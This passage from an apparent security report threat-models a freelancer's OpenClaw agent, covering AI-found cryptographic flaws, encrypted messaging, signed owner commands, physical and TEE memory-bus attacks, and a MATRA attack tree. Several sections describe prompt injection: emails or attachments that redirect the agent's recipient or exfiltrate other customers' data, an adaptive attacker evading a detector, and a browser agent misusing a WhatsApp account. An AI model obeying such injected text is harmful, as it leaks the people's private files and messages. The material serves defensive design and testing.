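- Protocols: the sequence of messages built from those algorithms has no gap like the one above.
- Implementations: the software that carries out the protocol has no exploitable flaws.
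- Keys: nobody but the rightful holder can use a private key.

### Standard algorithms and protocols

The cipher AES has been a US standard since 2001, and cryptographers have studied it more closely than almost any other. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, developed an attack on a weakened version of AES that is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The weakened version uses 7 rounds of scrambling instead of the usual 10. But the attack needs the victim to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ texts of the attacker's choosing, which would take more than a quadrillion years at a billion texts a second.

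HAWK, a newer signature scheme, did worse, although it had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. Mythos Preview took about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, to find an attack that halves HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. No deployed system uses HAWK, so none needed a replacement.

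Anthropic was testing its own model, and two of its researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the AES attack was correct. The results still give designers a reason to prefer old, heavily studied algorithms. The same model found a practical attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, and the attack ran in under an hour on a desktop computer. The full version of LEA remains unbroken, but Anthropic expects AI to find weaknesses in ciphers that have received too little scrutiny.

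The same preference applies to protocols. Researchers have spent years analysing TLS and the Signal protocol, which WhatsApp also uses, and have proved many of their properties mathematically. Nobody has done this for a protocol that a developer invents to connect an agent to its owner's phone. One of the OpenClaw flaws described earlier shows how such a design can go wrong. The software sent its gateway token to whatever gateway address the model supplied. Encrypting that connection wouldn't have helped, because the attacker was at the other end.

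### Flaws in cryptographic software

Programmers rarely write their own encryption. They use shared libraries, and AI systems searched those libraries intensively in 2026.

One flaw was in wolfSSL, a library common in small devices. A website proves its identity with a certificate, a document signed by an organisation that browsers and other programs trust. wolfSSL failed to check that the type of signature on a certificate matched the signer's key. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*, an attacker could forge a certificate for any site and intercept connections from programs that used the library. Claude found the flaw on 26 March 2026, and the maintainers released a fix on 8 April. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5194* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10.

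*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports weaknesses in the world's most popular cryptography libraries, including some that let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt traffic. The post omitted most of the details because the maintainers hadn't yet fixed the flaws, so readers couldn't check the claims when it appeared.

The record of OpenSSL, one of the most widely used libraries, is easier to check because its maintainers publish each flaw with the finder's name. Fort reports in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* that the AI system of his security company, AISLE, found three of the four flaws announced in September 2025 and five of the seven announced in April 2026. Schneier's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* quotes the company's account that the system also found all 12 in the January 2026 release.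 These are the company's own counts, though OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits AISLE's researchers, together with one from Anthropic, for one of the April flaws.

A flaw announced on 9 June in how OpenSSL handles S/MIME, a format for signed and encrypted mail, matters more to agents that read email. According to OpenSSL (2026), a specially made message could corrupt a program's memory while the program checked the signature, and might let the attacker run code. Thai Duong of Calif.io found the flaw in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic's researchers. It affected only programs that used an older set of OpenSSL functions. Adding signature checks to a mailbox also adds code that strangers can reach, and if the freelancer's mail software used those functions, a stranger could have attacked it with a single email before the model read the message.

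The same advisory covers a flaw that could make software accept a forged encrypted message. An attacker who had captured one genuine message could replace its contents, and the recipient's software would still report success. Four people reported this flaw separately between 12 March and 28 May, which suggests that an attacker may well find such a flaw before it is fixed.

Most flaws are less serious. On 25 August, OpenSSL (2026) announced nine more, three of moderate severity and six of low severity. Most would let an attacker crash a program or exhaust its memory, which could take an agent offline but wouldn't expose its files. One of the low-severity flaws could make a program accept an empty message as authentic without checking it, but only if the program called a particular function.

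As with OpenClaw's advisories, these counts partly reflect how hard people looked, so they don't show that cryptographic software got worse in 2026. The searches also lead to fixes, and Fort says AISLE wrote the accepted fixes for half of its findings. But these fixes protect the freelancer only once she installs them. OpenClaw runs on Node.js, which usually contains its own copy of OpenSSL, so updating the operating system may leave the old copy in use.

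A threat model should assume that an attacker will occasionally have a working exploit for the cryptographic software, at least until the owner updates it. The program that checks signatures on incoming mail should run without access to the owner's files and tokens, so that an attacker who exploits a flaw in it gains little.

### What quantum computers change

A sufficiently large quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which most key exchanges and signatures use today. No such machine is publicly known to exist. AES is much less vulnerable, and its longer keys leave a wide security margin.

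For stored messages, the risk begins before the machine exists. Someone can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it years later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the resulting deadline as a simple inequality. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the number of years it takes to change the encryption, and *z* the number of years until a capable quantum computer exists. The owner has a problem if

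*x* + *y* > *z*

A law firm may need to keep its files secret for ten years and take three years to change its systems. If a quantum computer that can break its current encryption arrives within 13 years, some of those files could be exposed while they still need to be secret. The freelancer's brochure orders will no longer be sensitive by then.

An attacker can use a quantum computer to forge a live command only while the recipient still accepts the old signature. If a command expires after ten minutes, forging its signature in 2040 achieves nothing. The risk is greater for keys that stay trusted for many years, such as one built into a device to verify software updates, because whoever breaks that key can sign new updates for as long as the device accepts it.

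In August 2024, the US standards institute NIST published its first three standards for cryptography that should withstand quantum computers: ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. NIST's November 2024 draft transition plan would discourage the most common strengths of RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography after 2030 and disallow both families after 2035. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre asks organisations to move their highest-priority systems to the new kind of cryptography by 2031 and the rest by 2035.

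Most owners only have to choose services that make the change for them. Signal, for example, added a quantum-resistant key exchange in 2023. New algorithms also bring new code and new mistakes. According to INCIBE, the wolfSSL flaw affected only installations that had ML-DSA or EdDSA, another newer signature type, switched on. Rushing to replace signatures on short-lived commands would therefore carry some risk for little immediate benefit.

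### End-to-end encryption when one end is an agent

With end-to-end encryption, only the communicating devices can read a message, and the service between them can't. Messaging apps began to make it the default around 2011, according to Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (2025). Ristić (2026) writes in *Messaging Encryption Has Come a Long Way, but Falls Short* that its adoption by the dominant platforms gave users much-needed privacy.

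When Maria writes to the freelancer on WhatsApp, her phone encrypts the message and the agent's gateway decrypts it, because the gateway is logged in as one of the freelancer's devices. OpenClaw then saves a readable transcript on the host. If the model runs at an outside provider, the gateway encrypts the text again and sends it to the provider, which decrypts it for the model to process. WhatsApp still can't read the message, but the provider can, unless it uses hardware designed to keep its own staff out. Maria may not know that the provider is involved.

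If the model runs on the home computer, the provider no longer receives the messages, but the host still keeps a readable copy. An attacker who wants Maria's old messages would do better to steal those transcripts than to record encrypted traffic and wait for a quantum computer that can decrypt it.

The table compares the services before an agent joins. With any of them, the agent's host can also read the messages, and so can the model provider if there is one.

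| Service | Who can read messages, apart from sender and recipient | Who could alter or insert messages |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Nobody at the service | The service can block or delay messages. To insert one, it would have to substitute a false key, which users can detect by comparing safety numbers |
| WhatsApp | Nobody at the service for personal chats. A business may let a supplier, including Meta, handle its messages | As for Signal, plus any supplier that handles a business's messages |
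| Telegram bot | Telegram, and anyone who has the bot's token | Telegram. Someone with the token can also send messages as the bot |
| Slack | Slack, apps with permission, and workspace owners where their plan and the law allow exports | Slack, and apps within their permissions |
| Email | Both mail providers, and the administrators of company mailboxes | Both providers. DKIM can reveal changes made between them |

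Telegram offers end-to-end encryption only in its "secret chats", which bots can't join. A Telegram agent therefore depends on Telegram's honesty and security in a way that a Signal agent doesn't depend on Signal's. Ordinary email also lacks end-to-end encryption. S/MIME and PGP can add it, but few customers use either.

A mail provider can scan messages for attacks before they reach the agent, but WhatsApp can't inspect the text of an end-to-end encrypted chat. Any filter for hostile text in those chats has to run on the agent's host or at the model provider.

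### Do agents undermine encrypted messaging?

Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, argues that AI agents threaten secure messaging because an agent would need access to a user's Signal contacts and messages. She says attackers could exploit that access, which "nullifies our reason for being" (Nolan, 2025, *AI agents are an ‘existential threat’ to secure messaging*). She is mainly concerned about companies that build agents into phone and computer operating systems, where an app such as Signal has little control over what the agent reads.

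The Star's *AI agents ‘perilous’ for secure apps such as Signal, Whittaker says* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Signal president Meredith Whittaker called deeper integration of agents into devices "pretty perilous" for encrypted services. It also reports her warning that data gathered in the context window, the text a model is currently working with, is at greater risk. According to CyberInsider's *Signal president warns AI agents are making encryption irrelevant*, she accepts that the mathematics of encryption is sound but argues that agents get around its protection.

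Meta, which owns WhatsApp, presents some of its AI tools, such as scam detectors, as safety improvements. Nolan reports that the company says its AI features work only when users choose to use them, and that its assistant can't read messages unless someone explicitly sends them to it.

The two sides are mostly describing different products. An assistant that sees only what a user sends it leaves the rest of the chat encrypted, while an agent with full access to the device can read everything on it. Both sides also have an interest in the outcome, since Signal competes on privacy and Meta is adding AI to its apps.

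End-to-end encryption has never stopped a recipient from sharing a message, so Maria has always had to trust the freelancer not to forward her chats. But an agent may automatically pass every message to a provider, whereas a person chooses which ones to forward. An attacker who manipulates the agent may get years of conversations at once. The WhatsApp demonstration with OpenAI's Atlas browser supports Whittaker on this point, because the agent misused the user's account while WhatsApp's encryption stayed intact.

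Whittaker is right that encryption no longer gives its usual protection to chats that an agent can read. Whether that threatens encrypted messaging as a whole depends on how many people give agents this access and whether operating systems grant it by default. The freelancer can reduce the loss by connecting the agent to a separate business number and keeping her private chats off it. She should also tell customers that an AI provider processes their messages.

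### A signed command from the owner

Since attackers can take over chat accounts, the freelancer may want stronger proof that an instruction comes from her. OpenClaw's threat model recommends verifying senders cryptographically "where possible". OpenClaw's gateway checks who is connecting at login, and the project rejects the idea that every message to the gateway needs its own signature. The design below goes further for commands that could do serious harm.

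The freelancer's phone holds a private signing key, ideally in its security chip, and the gateway has only the matching public key. When she wants the agent to act, an app on the phone signs four fields together:

```
text:    Send proofs.pdf to maria@hartleyfoods.example
agent:   studio-agent-1
number:  9c41e07ab2d85f36
expires: 2026-10-07 15:10 UTC
```

If *t* is the text, *a* the agent identifier, *n* the one-time number and *e* the expiry, the signature is

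*s* = Sign(private key, (*t*, *a*, *n*, *e*))

Ordinary code in the gateway checks the command before the model sees it.

1. It verifies *s* with the public key and rejects the command if any field has changed.
2. It compares *a* with its own agent's identifier.
3. It checks that the current time is before *e*.
4. It looks up *n* in a list of numbers it has already accepted, rejects a repeat, and otherwise adds *n* to the list.
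5. It passes *t* to the agent as a command from the owner.

The gateway can delete each number once its command has expired, which keeps the list short. The gateway's clock must be accurate, because if it were set back, the gateway could accept an expired command whose number it had already deleted.

A thief who takes over the freelancer's WhatsApp account can't produce a valid signature without her signing key. An eavesdropper can copy a valid command but can't reuse it or change the recipient. The agent identifier stops anyone from passing a command meant for her private agent to the one that serves customers, much as Dolev and Yao's repair tied each message to a name. The expiry time stops an attacker from holding back a command and delivering it a week later. Copying the gateway's files doesn't help an attacker either, because they contain only the public key. However, malware that can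 edit those files could put the attacker's key there.

Suppose the freelancer signs the command "Read Hartley-brief.pdf and do what Maria needs". The signature covers the file's name but not the text inside, which may contain an attacker's instructions. She could include a hash of the file in the signed command, as DKIM does for the body of an email. The gateway would then detect a substituted file, but a file that already contained the attacker's instructions when she signed would still match the hash. Her wording adds to the problem by leaving the model to decide what Maria needs.

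A user can sign a genuine approval for the wrong action if the request is misleading. Suppose an injected email has changed the address the agent plans to use, and the agent asks the user to approve "Send Maria her proofs". If the user signs that sentence, the signature is genuine but the files go to the attacker. The approval screen should therefore come from ordinary code that displays the actual recipient and file, and the signature should cover those details instead of the agent's description.

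OpenClaw's command approvals already work partly this way. When the owner approves a command for a paired device, the gateway keeps the prepared version and rejects later changes to the command, its folder or its session. If the command runs a script through another program, OpenClaw refuses to run it unless it can identify exactly one local file to tie the approval to. The maintainers acknowledge that these checks don't cover every way a program can load further code.

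Even when the screen is accurate, the freelancer might approve sending `proofs.pdf` without noticing that the file contains another customer's prices. Signatures are most useful when the action is narrow enough for her to judge at a glance, such as sending one file to one known address. To limit the number of approvals, she should reserve signed commands for payments, new recipients and changes to the agent's settings. Customers like Maria are unlikely to install a signing app for a brochure order, so the agent will still have to treat their messages as unproven.

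### Which assumptions a designer can rely on

| Assumption | Can the designer rely on it? | What limits the damage if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithms hold | Yes, if they are established and data that must stay secret for many years gets quantum-resistant key exchange | Software that can switch to another algorithm, and deleting old messages |
| Protocols are sound | Yes for current TLS and the Signal protocol, but not for a home-made design without expert review | Confirming important changes through another channel |
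| Implementations have no exploitable flaws | No | Prompt updates, and keeping the code that checks messages away from files and tokens |
| Keys stay secret | Only while the device that holds them is uncompromised | Hardware-held keys, short-lived credentials and revocation |

The freelancer's security claim can exclude attackers who can break AES, since they would have far more valuable targets and she couldn't design around them. It still has to cover attackers who exploit an old copy of OpenSSL, because she can update it in a few minutes. She can claim that nobody without her signing key can make the gateway accept a new command as hers. That claim holds only while she controls the phone and the gateway's files are intact, and it doesn't cover what the agent reads while carrying out a command she signed.

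## Physical assumptions: theft, brief access and the machine's operator

Someone with physical access to the freelancer's phone or the gateway's computer may be able to bypass her signed commands without sending the agent a message. Who could get that access depends mostly on where the agent runs.

| Place | Who can touch it | Usual state | Main physical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | The owner, people near her, and whoever finds or steals it | Asleep or locked, often away from home | Loss and theft |
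| Always-on home computer | Household members, guests and burglars | Running, with its disk unlocked | A few minutes' use by someone she knows |
| Rented server | The hosting company's staff and contractors | Running | An operator who reads its disk or memory |
| Vendor's cloud | Staff of the vendor and of any data centre it uses | Running | The same, for many customers at once |

An authority with a court order can reach all four by seizing the equipment or ordering a company to hand over what it holds.

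### What disk encryption protects

OpenClaw advises owners to encrypt the whole disk of the machine that runs the gateway. The computer then stores all files in scrambled form and needs a key to read them. It gets the key from a passphrase or a security chip when it starts, and keeps it in memory until it shuts down.

If a burglar unplugs the freelancer's computer, the memory soon loses its contents and the encrypted disk is unreadable without the key. But while the computer is running, the operating system decrypts files for any program with permission to open them. Locking the screen stops people from using the keyboard to open files but leaves the key in memory. The disk must stay unlocked for the agent to answer customers overnight, so encryption protects an always-on computer mainly after the power is cut.

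How well disk encryption protects a stolen computer depends on how the computer starts. An owner who wants the agent to restart by itself after a power cut may let the security chip release the key automatically. A thief who plugs the machine in then gets as far as the login screen, and a short PIN may be all that protects the files.

Security hardware normally limits how often someone can guess a PIN. It relies partly on state stored in a flash chip on the mainboard, so an attacker who could restore an older copy could get used-up guesses back. To prevent this, some flash chips include a counter that only goes up. *Hello Again* (2026) describes a way around this protection that lets an attacker try one Windows Hello PIN after another. The researchers built a circuit board that sits between the flash chip and the rest of the computer, and installed it on a Framework Laptop 13 mainboard. On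 AMD systems, a flaw in how the counter is used made the attack possible even with a sound flash chip. On Intel systems, a weakness made it easier to exploit a fault in Winbond chips.

A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possibilities, so it offers little protection once the limit on guesses is gone. The attack requires custom hardware and reverse engineering for each manufacturer, so a thief who plans to resell the laptop is unlikely to attempt it. A long passphrase at start-up would protect the freelancer better against anyone who does, but she would have to type it after every power cut.

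Backups need encryption too, because a burglar who takes the computer may well take a backup drive kept beside it. OpenClaw's threat model lists exposed configuration backups as one way to steal tokens.

### A minute at an unlocked computer

A visitor who sits down at the freelancer's computer while she answers the door does not have to break any encryption. They could copy the agent's folder to a USB stick and get the same data a one-time infostealer would take.

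They could also give themselves lasting access by requesting a pairing code on their own phone and approving it at her keyboard. OpenClaw automatically approves new devices that connect from the same computer, so a browser opened there may be able to join without a code.

Neither step exploits a flaw, because the gateway treats anyone using the owner's account as the owner. The freelancer can lock the screen whenever she leaves the room and run the agent under a separate user account with its own password. She should also check the admitted senders and paired devices occasionally, since an entry she doesn't recognise may be the only trace of the visit.

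These habits help much less against someone she lives with. A controlling partner may know her PIN, may have set up the computer, and can keep trying or pressure her to unlock it. Removing their access can put her in danger if they notice, so she may need help from a domestic abuse service before she changes any settings. An agent makes the exposure worse because it can summarise her mail, chats and calendar on request.

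### Losing the phone that approves actions

If the freelancer loses her phone while it is locked, the signing key in its security chip is fairly safe, especially if the app asks for a fingerprint or PIN before each signature. The lock screen may still show message previews, including login codes. A thief can also move the SIM card to another phone and receive her text messages there, unless she has set a PIN on the card.

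A phone snatched while unlocked is more serious. The thief can instruct the agent from the owner's WhatsApp account and may also have the app that approves those instructions. If so, two checks that looked independent fail together. Asking for a PIN at each approval prevents this, provided the PIN differs from the one that unlocks the phone and the thief hasn't watched the owner type it.

She can limit the damage by using the home computer to delete the phone's public key from the gateway and unpair the phone. The gateway will then reject new commands signed with the phone's key, even if the thief later unlocks the phone. She needs a second way to approve actions, such as a spare key in a drawer, or she may be tempted to turn approvals off until the new phone arrives.

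### A guest on the home network

A guest who has the Wi-Fi password can learn about the agent without touching the machine. OpenClaw can announce the gateway over multicast DNS (Apple's version is called Bonjour), which devices on a local network use to find one another. According to OpenClaw's discovery documentation, the announcements start automatically on Macs, but owners have to turn them on under Linux and Windows.

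An OpenClaw gateway announces itself on the network, so any device there can see that it is running and on which computer. In "full" mode the announcement also contains the path to the installed program, which reveals the owner's username, and the port for SSH, a service for logging in remotely. The default "minimal" mode leaves out both, and owners can turn the announcements off.

A dishonest guest could use this information to choose which machine to try when the room is empty. It doesn't let them connect from their own device, because the gateway normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. Docker installations need more care because they accept connections from the local network by default and rely on the gateway's token or password to keep strangers out.

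False announcements were a bigger problem, because announcements carry no proof of who sent them. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-26327* (2026), OpenClaw's iOS and macOS apps used the address in an announcement to decide where to connect. The iOS and Android apps also let an announcement replace the stored certificate fingerprint they use to recognise the real gateway. An attacker on a shared network could therefore announce a false gateway and might collect the credentials the app sent to it, according to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-26327*.

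Version 2026.2.14 fixed the flaw. OpenClaw now tells developers to treat these details as hints and to have the user confirm a new fingerprint. The freelancer can hide the announcements from visitors by giving them a guest network separate from her own devices. On a laptop, she should turn the announcements off, because she can't choose who else uses the Wi-Fi in a café.

### Seizure by an authority

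Police who search a home may find the agent's computer running. Trained investigators can keep it powered while they copy its memory, including the disk key, so an owner can't rely on disk encryption to protect an always-on machine from them. A laptop that is completely shut down is much better protected, though courts in some countries can order the owner to give up the passphrase.

The authority may not need her computer, because it can order the mail provider, Slack, the hosting company or the model provider to hand over what they can read. Renting a server abroad changes which courts have direct power over the machine, but those courts may still cooperate with the authorities at home.

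Keeping less data on the machine limits what is exposed if it is seized or stolen. OpenClaw recommends deleting old transcripts and logs the owner doesn't need. It also notes that sandbox folders can accumulate copies of files the agent has handled, so deleting the original may leave a copy on the disk.

### How hardware can exclude the operator

Ordinary disk encryption doesn't protect a rented server from its operator, because the operator can read the disk key from the virtual machine's memory. A trusted execution environment is a hardware-isolated area of a processor meant to protect code and data even from the machine's operator. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes the technology as separating who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data.

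The customer needs some way to check that a distant server really has this protection. Remote attestation provides it.

1. The processor encrypts the protected program's memory with a key that the operator can't read.
2. It computes a hash of the code that it has loaded.
3. It signs a report containing the hash, using a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
4. The customer's device verifies the signature and compares the hash with that of the software it expects.
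5. If both are right, the device sends its data, encrypted so that only the protected program can read it.

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) note that customers increasingly use TDX for private AI processing, but the protected virtual machine still shares physical hardware with the host.

Apple and Meta have both published threat models for AI services that use attestation. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, handles requests that are too large for an iPhone or Mac. Apple requires the servers to delete each user's data after answering and gives its staff no way to log in, even during an outage. The device sends requests only to servers whose software appears in a public log that outside researchers can inspect. To guard against physical tampering, Apple photographs the servers' components in high resolution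 before sealing them, and routes requests so that an attacker who compromises a server can't steer a chosen person's data to it.

WhatsApp's Private Processing, which Meta described in April 2025, runs features such as summaries of unread messages. Its threat model includes Meta's insiders and suppliers, as well as malicious users, as possible attackers. Requests travel through another company's relay, which hides the user's network address from Meta. The service runs in confidential virtual machines, the type of protection TDX and SEV-SNP provide, so Meta relies on chip manufacturers for guarantees that Apple builds into its own processors.

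Both designs sharply reduce the number of employees who could read a message, but users still have to trust each company to guard its buildings. Neither service hosts an OpenClaw gateway, and a protected model would not protect the transcripts on the freelancer's home computer. Attestation also would not stop a prompt injection, because it identifies the code that is running but does not check the text that code will read.

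### The memory-bus attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on trusted execution environments. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that an attacker inserts between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Memory | Affected technology | Equipment cost | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | The ability to read and change protected memory |
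| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Second-hand electronics | A server's attestation key, within 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from AMD virtual machines |

SGX, Intel's older technology, protects single programs. The cost given for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the attack with the University of Birmingham. The time given for WireTap comes from SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

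All three exploit a compromise in how server processors encrypt memory. If *k* is the key, *a* the address in memory and *d* the data, the processor stores

*c* = Encrypt(*k*, *a*, *d*)

In the memory encryption that *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext *c*. Someone watching the memory can't decrypt *c* but can recognise it when it reappears. Battering RAM exploits the same weakness differently, by making several addresses lead to one physical location in memory.

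Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, used that recognition to steal a secret key. They first modified the server's operating system so that the data they wanted passed through the one memory channel they could observe. Before signing, Intel's attestation software fills a table with values, and the researchers recorded the ciphertext of each entry. During signing, pieces of the secret key determine which entries the software looks up. The researchers matched each lookup with their recordings and recovered the key from a single signature.

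With that key, an attacker can sign a false report that any computer is a genuine, fully updated TDX machine. The researchers ran AI workloads with no protection and still passed the checks, partly by presenting an attestation from an Nvidia graphics processor in a different computer. A customer would not have detected this by verifying every signature.

Earlier research had estimated that such equipment cost about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs with second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, so a technician who can open the case but can't log in would need an accomplice or a second attack.

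The manufacturers don't dispute the results. Intel replied to Battering RAM and WireTap that its memory encryption was never meant to stop attackers with an interposer, and it assigned no CVE. It said some newer Xeon processors have an integrity mode that gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) extends the list of affected processors from third-generation Xeons to the fourth and fifth generations and Xeon 6, and still treats interposer attacks as out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also says physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD plans no mitigation.

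Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a software update can't change the memory encryption of existing processors. Some services have instead started to check that a server is in a known data centre, or to accept only processors they know to be in a secure place.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, a 2026 follow-up, describes a software-only attack, requiring no interposer, that extracts the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation key. A threat model that excludes physical attacks doesn't exclude this one, and physical security wouldn't stop an operator from trying it.

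### When it is reasonable to exclude physical attacks

The freelancer can reasonably leave most physical attacks out of the threat model because each reaches so few victims. An interposer attack on a rented server would require a corrupt employee and would expose only some brochure orders.

Leaving physical attacks out of a threat model is reasonable only if the machine is hard to reach, since the equipment for such attacks has become cheap. Most attackers can't walk into a large cloud company's data centre, and *Attestable Audit* (2026) notes that these companies often keep the locations secret. It recommends that a neutral party with no reason to cheat run the protected servers. Physical attacks can't be ruled out when the customer relies on attestation alone and doesn't know who has the server. An attacker can then buy a suitable machine, extract its key at home and use that key to vouch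 for any other computer. A small hosting company that offers "confidential" AI agents should therefore be able to show where its processors are.

A threat model that excludes physical access because it is rare across all owners leaves some people unprotected against the attacker they are likely to face. A partner may already have access to the machine, and a state can send officers with a warrant to get it.

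| Place | Owner mainly at risk from remote crime | Owner at risk from someone at home | Owner who may interest a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Assume theft while locked. Exclude attacks on the hardware if start-up needs a long passphrase | Assume that the person can unlock it | Assume seizure and expert work on the hardware |
| Always-on home computer | Assume that a guest gets a minute at it and that a burglar unplugs it | Assume full control of the agent and its accounts | Assume seizure while it runs, with the disk unlocked |
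| Rented server | Exclude a hostile operator if the company is established | Assume that the person can log in from the owner's devices | Assume that the operator hands over the disk and memory |
| Vendor's cloud | Exclude attacks on the hardware, but plan for a breach at the vendor | Assume that the person can log in from the owner's devices | Assume that the vendor hands over whatever it can read, and don't rely on attestation alone |

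A business that holds many clients' files should be stricter about rented machines than the first column is. Its threat model should include a dishonest insider at the hosting company, because one theft there could expose every client. For an owner at risk from someone at home, moving the agent out of the house helps only if she can reach it from a device and an account that person doesn't know about.

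## A complete threat model, worked through for three deployments

The freelancer can now turn her assumptions into a written threat model that someone else can check.

### The freelancer's threat model

- Assets: customers' files and messages, the mailbox, the tokens that log the agent in, the home computer, her reputation, and the money she pays for the model.
- Attackers: anyone who can email her, an approved customer or someone using that customer's account, anyone who posts in the client's Slack workspace, and the author of any page or file the agent opens. A thief who copies the agent's folder once and a visitor who gets a minute in her office also count.
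- Capabilities: the attacker knows how the agent works, has practised on a copy, can send any number of messages and can wait weeks for a stored instruction to take effect. In any run that reads the attacker's text, the attacker chooses the model's output.

The table lists what she leaves out.

| Left out | Reason | The exclusion ends if |
|---|---|---|
| Malware she installs by accident, within the account it infects | No setting in the agent can hold against it | The malware arrived through the agent |
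| Administrator control of the computer | The agent has no administrator rights and can't control Docker | She grants it either |
| Malicious skills | She installs only skills that she has read | She installs one unread |
| Broken standard encryption | Attackers who can do this have better targets | Her files must stay secret for many years |
| Tampering with hardware | Each attack reaches very few victims | She takes on work that interests a state |
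| A hostile person in her household | She has no reason to expect one | That changes |
| Actions she approves after seeing the exact file and recipient | No check can tell a mistaken approval from a sound one | The screen hides or misstates a detail |

Her main claim covers everyone who reaches the agent through text:

> Unless the freelancer approves the exact action, an attacker can't run a command on the home computer, get one customer's files or messages sent to any account except that customer's or the freelancer's, or leave anything behind that affects the agent's work for anyone else.

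A thief who copies the agent's folder can't use it to access her accounts once she has revoked the tokens, and a visitor who finds the screen locked can't approve a new sender or device.

One counterexample disproves the main claim. To look for one, a tester can replace the model with a short program that requests whatever tool calls an attacker would want, which avoids having to write an email that fools the model. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on enforcing permissions outside the model, used a similar method. It inserted a benchmark's malicious tool calls directly into the run, so the outcome depended mainly on the enforcement and hardly at all on whether the model was fooled.

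Tests with a real model need emails that adapt to her defences. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker that adapts using only whether each attempt succeeded. The PIGuard detector had blocked all of a benchmark's fixed attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but the adaptive attacker got past it 28% of the time.

### What changes for a team in Slack and for a public mailbox

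Suppose a software company gives its staff a shared agent in Slack, and a web shop uses another agent to answer its support mailbox. Most of the freelancer's threat model applies to both, but these lines change.

| Line | Team agent in Slack | Public support mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | The team's documents and code, and any live system the agent can change | Every customer's records, the power to issue refunds, and the shop's ability to answer mail |
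| Attackers | Someone using a colleague's account, a guest in a channel, or an outsider whose text a colleague shares | Anyone with an email address, including real customers |
| Added capability | Asking for anything the agent can do for any member | Getting an automatic answer to each attempt |
| Exclusion to drop | Administrator control, because the machine holds many clients' data | Approved actions, because nobody can check every reply |
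| Exclusion to add | A hostile colleague, if everyone who can reach the agent is on one team whose members trust each other | None |
| Claim | One hijacked account can't make the agent change a live system or send anything outside the workspace | An email can't make the agent change a record, or reveal one to anyone but the customer it belongs to |

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may allow access to a system without establishing which actions its holder may take. In the team's case, the company therefore needs a rule for each action as well as a list of members. Changes to live systems should need a second person's approval in a different application, because a thief using a colleague's Slack account could otherwise approve their own request. If the company invites a client's staff into the channel, it can no longer rule out hostile members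 and should give the guests a separate agent.

The support mailbox can't use an allowlist, because it must answer people the shop doesn't know. The shop can still limit what each sender learns. Ordinary code looks up the record that matches the sender's address and sends the answer to the address stored in that record, ignoring any other reply address in the email. This keeps the answer from someone who forges a customer's address, but not from someone who has hijacked the customer's mailbox. The shop also needs a daily spending limit, because anyone can run up costs by emailing the agent.

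### MATRA: a malicious customer writes to support

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) analyses a deployment much like the support mailbox. A solo developer runs an online booking platform and uses OpenClaw on a workstation, giving it instructions through Telegram. An email plugin lets the agent read and answer customers' support messages. The agent can also query the live database, which contains every customer's bookings and invoices.

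MATRA is a method for estimating the risks of one particular deployment, and it has four stages.

1. The analyst draws how data moves through the system and lists the assets. The booking platform had seven.
2. The owner rates how much harm would follow if someone read, altered or blocked each asset. This gave nine harmful outcomes, eight of them with a high impact.
3. For each outcome, the analyst draws an attack tree, with the harm at the top and the steps an attacker needs below it.
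4. The analyst rates the likelihood of each path and combines it with the impact.

One of the nine outcomes is that a customer obtains other customers' data. This is its tree, slightly shortened:

```
Other customers' data reaches the attacker
├── Manipulate the model (required)
│   └── Hidden instructions in a support email's attachment
└── Get the data out (required)
    ├── A command that contacts an outside server
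    ├── An email that the agent sends
    ├── An image address in a Telegram reply, which loads by itself
    └── A link in a Telegram reply, if someone clicks it
```

Each path gets a rating of low, moderate or high, based on whether the attacker has the necessary skill and whether the existing controls would stop them. An attacker picks the easiest path, so the highest rating in each branch counts. Both branches have to succeed, so the lower of the two results becomes the likelihood of the whole attack:

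likelihood = min(highest rating for manipulation, highest rating for getting data out)

The malicious customer has little technical skill but doesn't need much, because they can write to the support address and only have to make the message convincing. The overall risk scale runs from 1 to 9.

| Controls | Manipulation | Getting data out | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | High | High | 9 (very high) |
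| Docker sandbox without network access | High | High | 9 (very high) |
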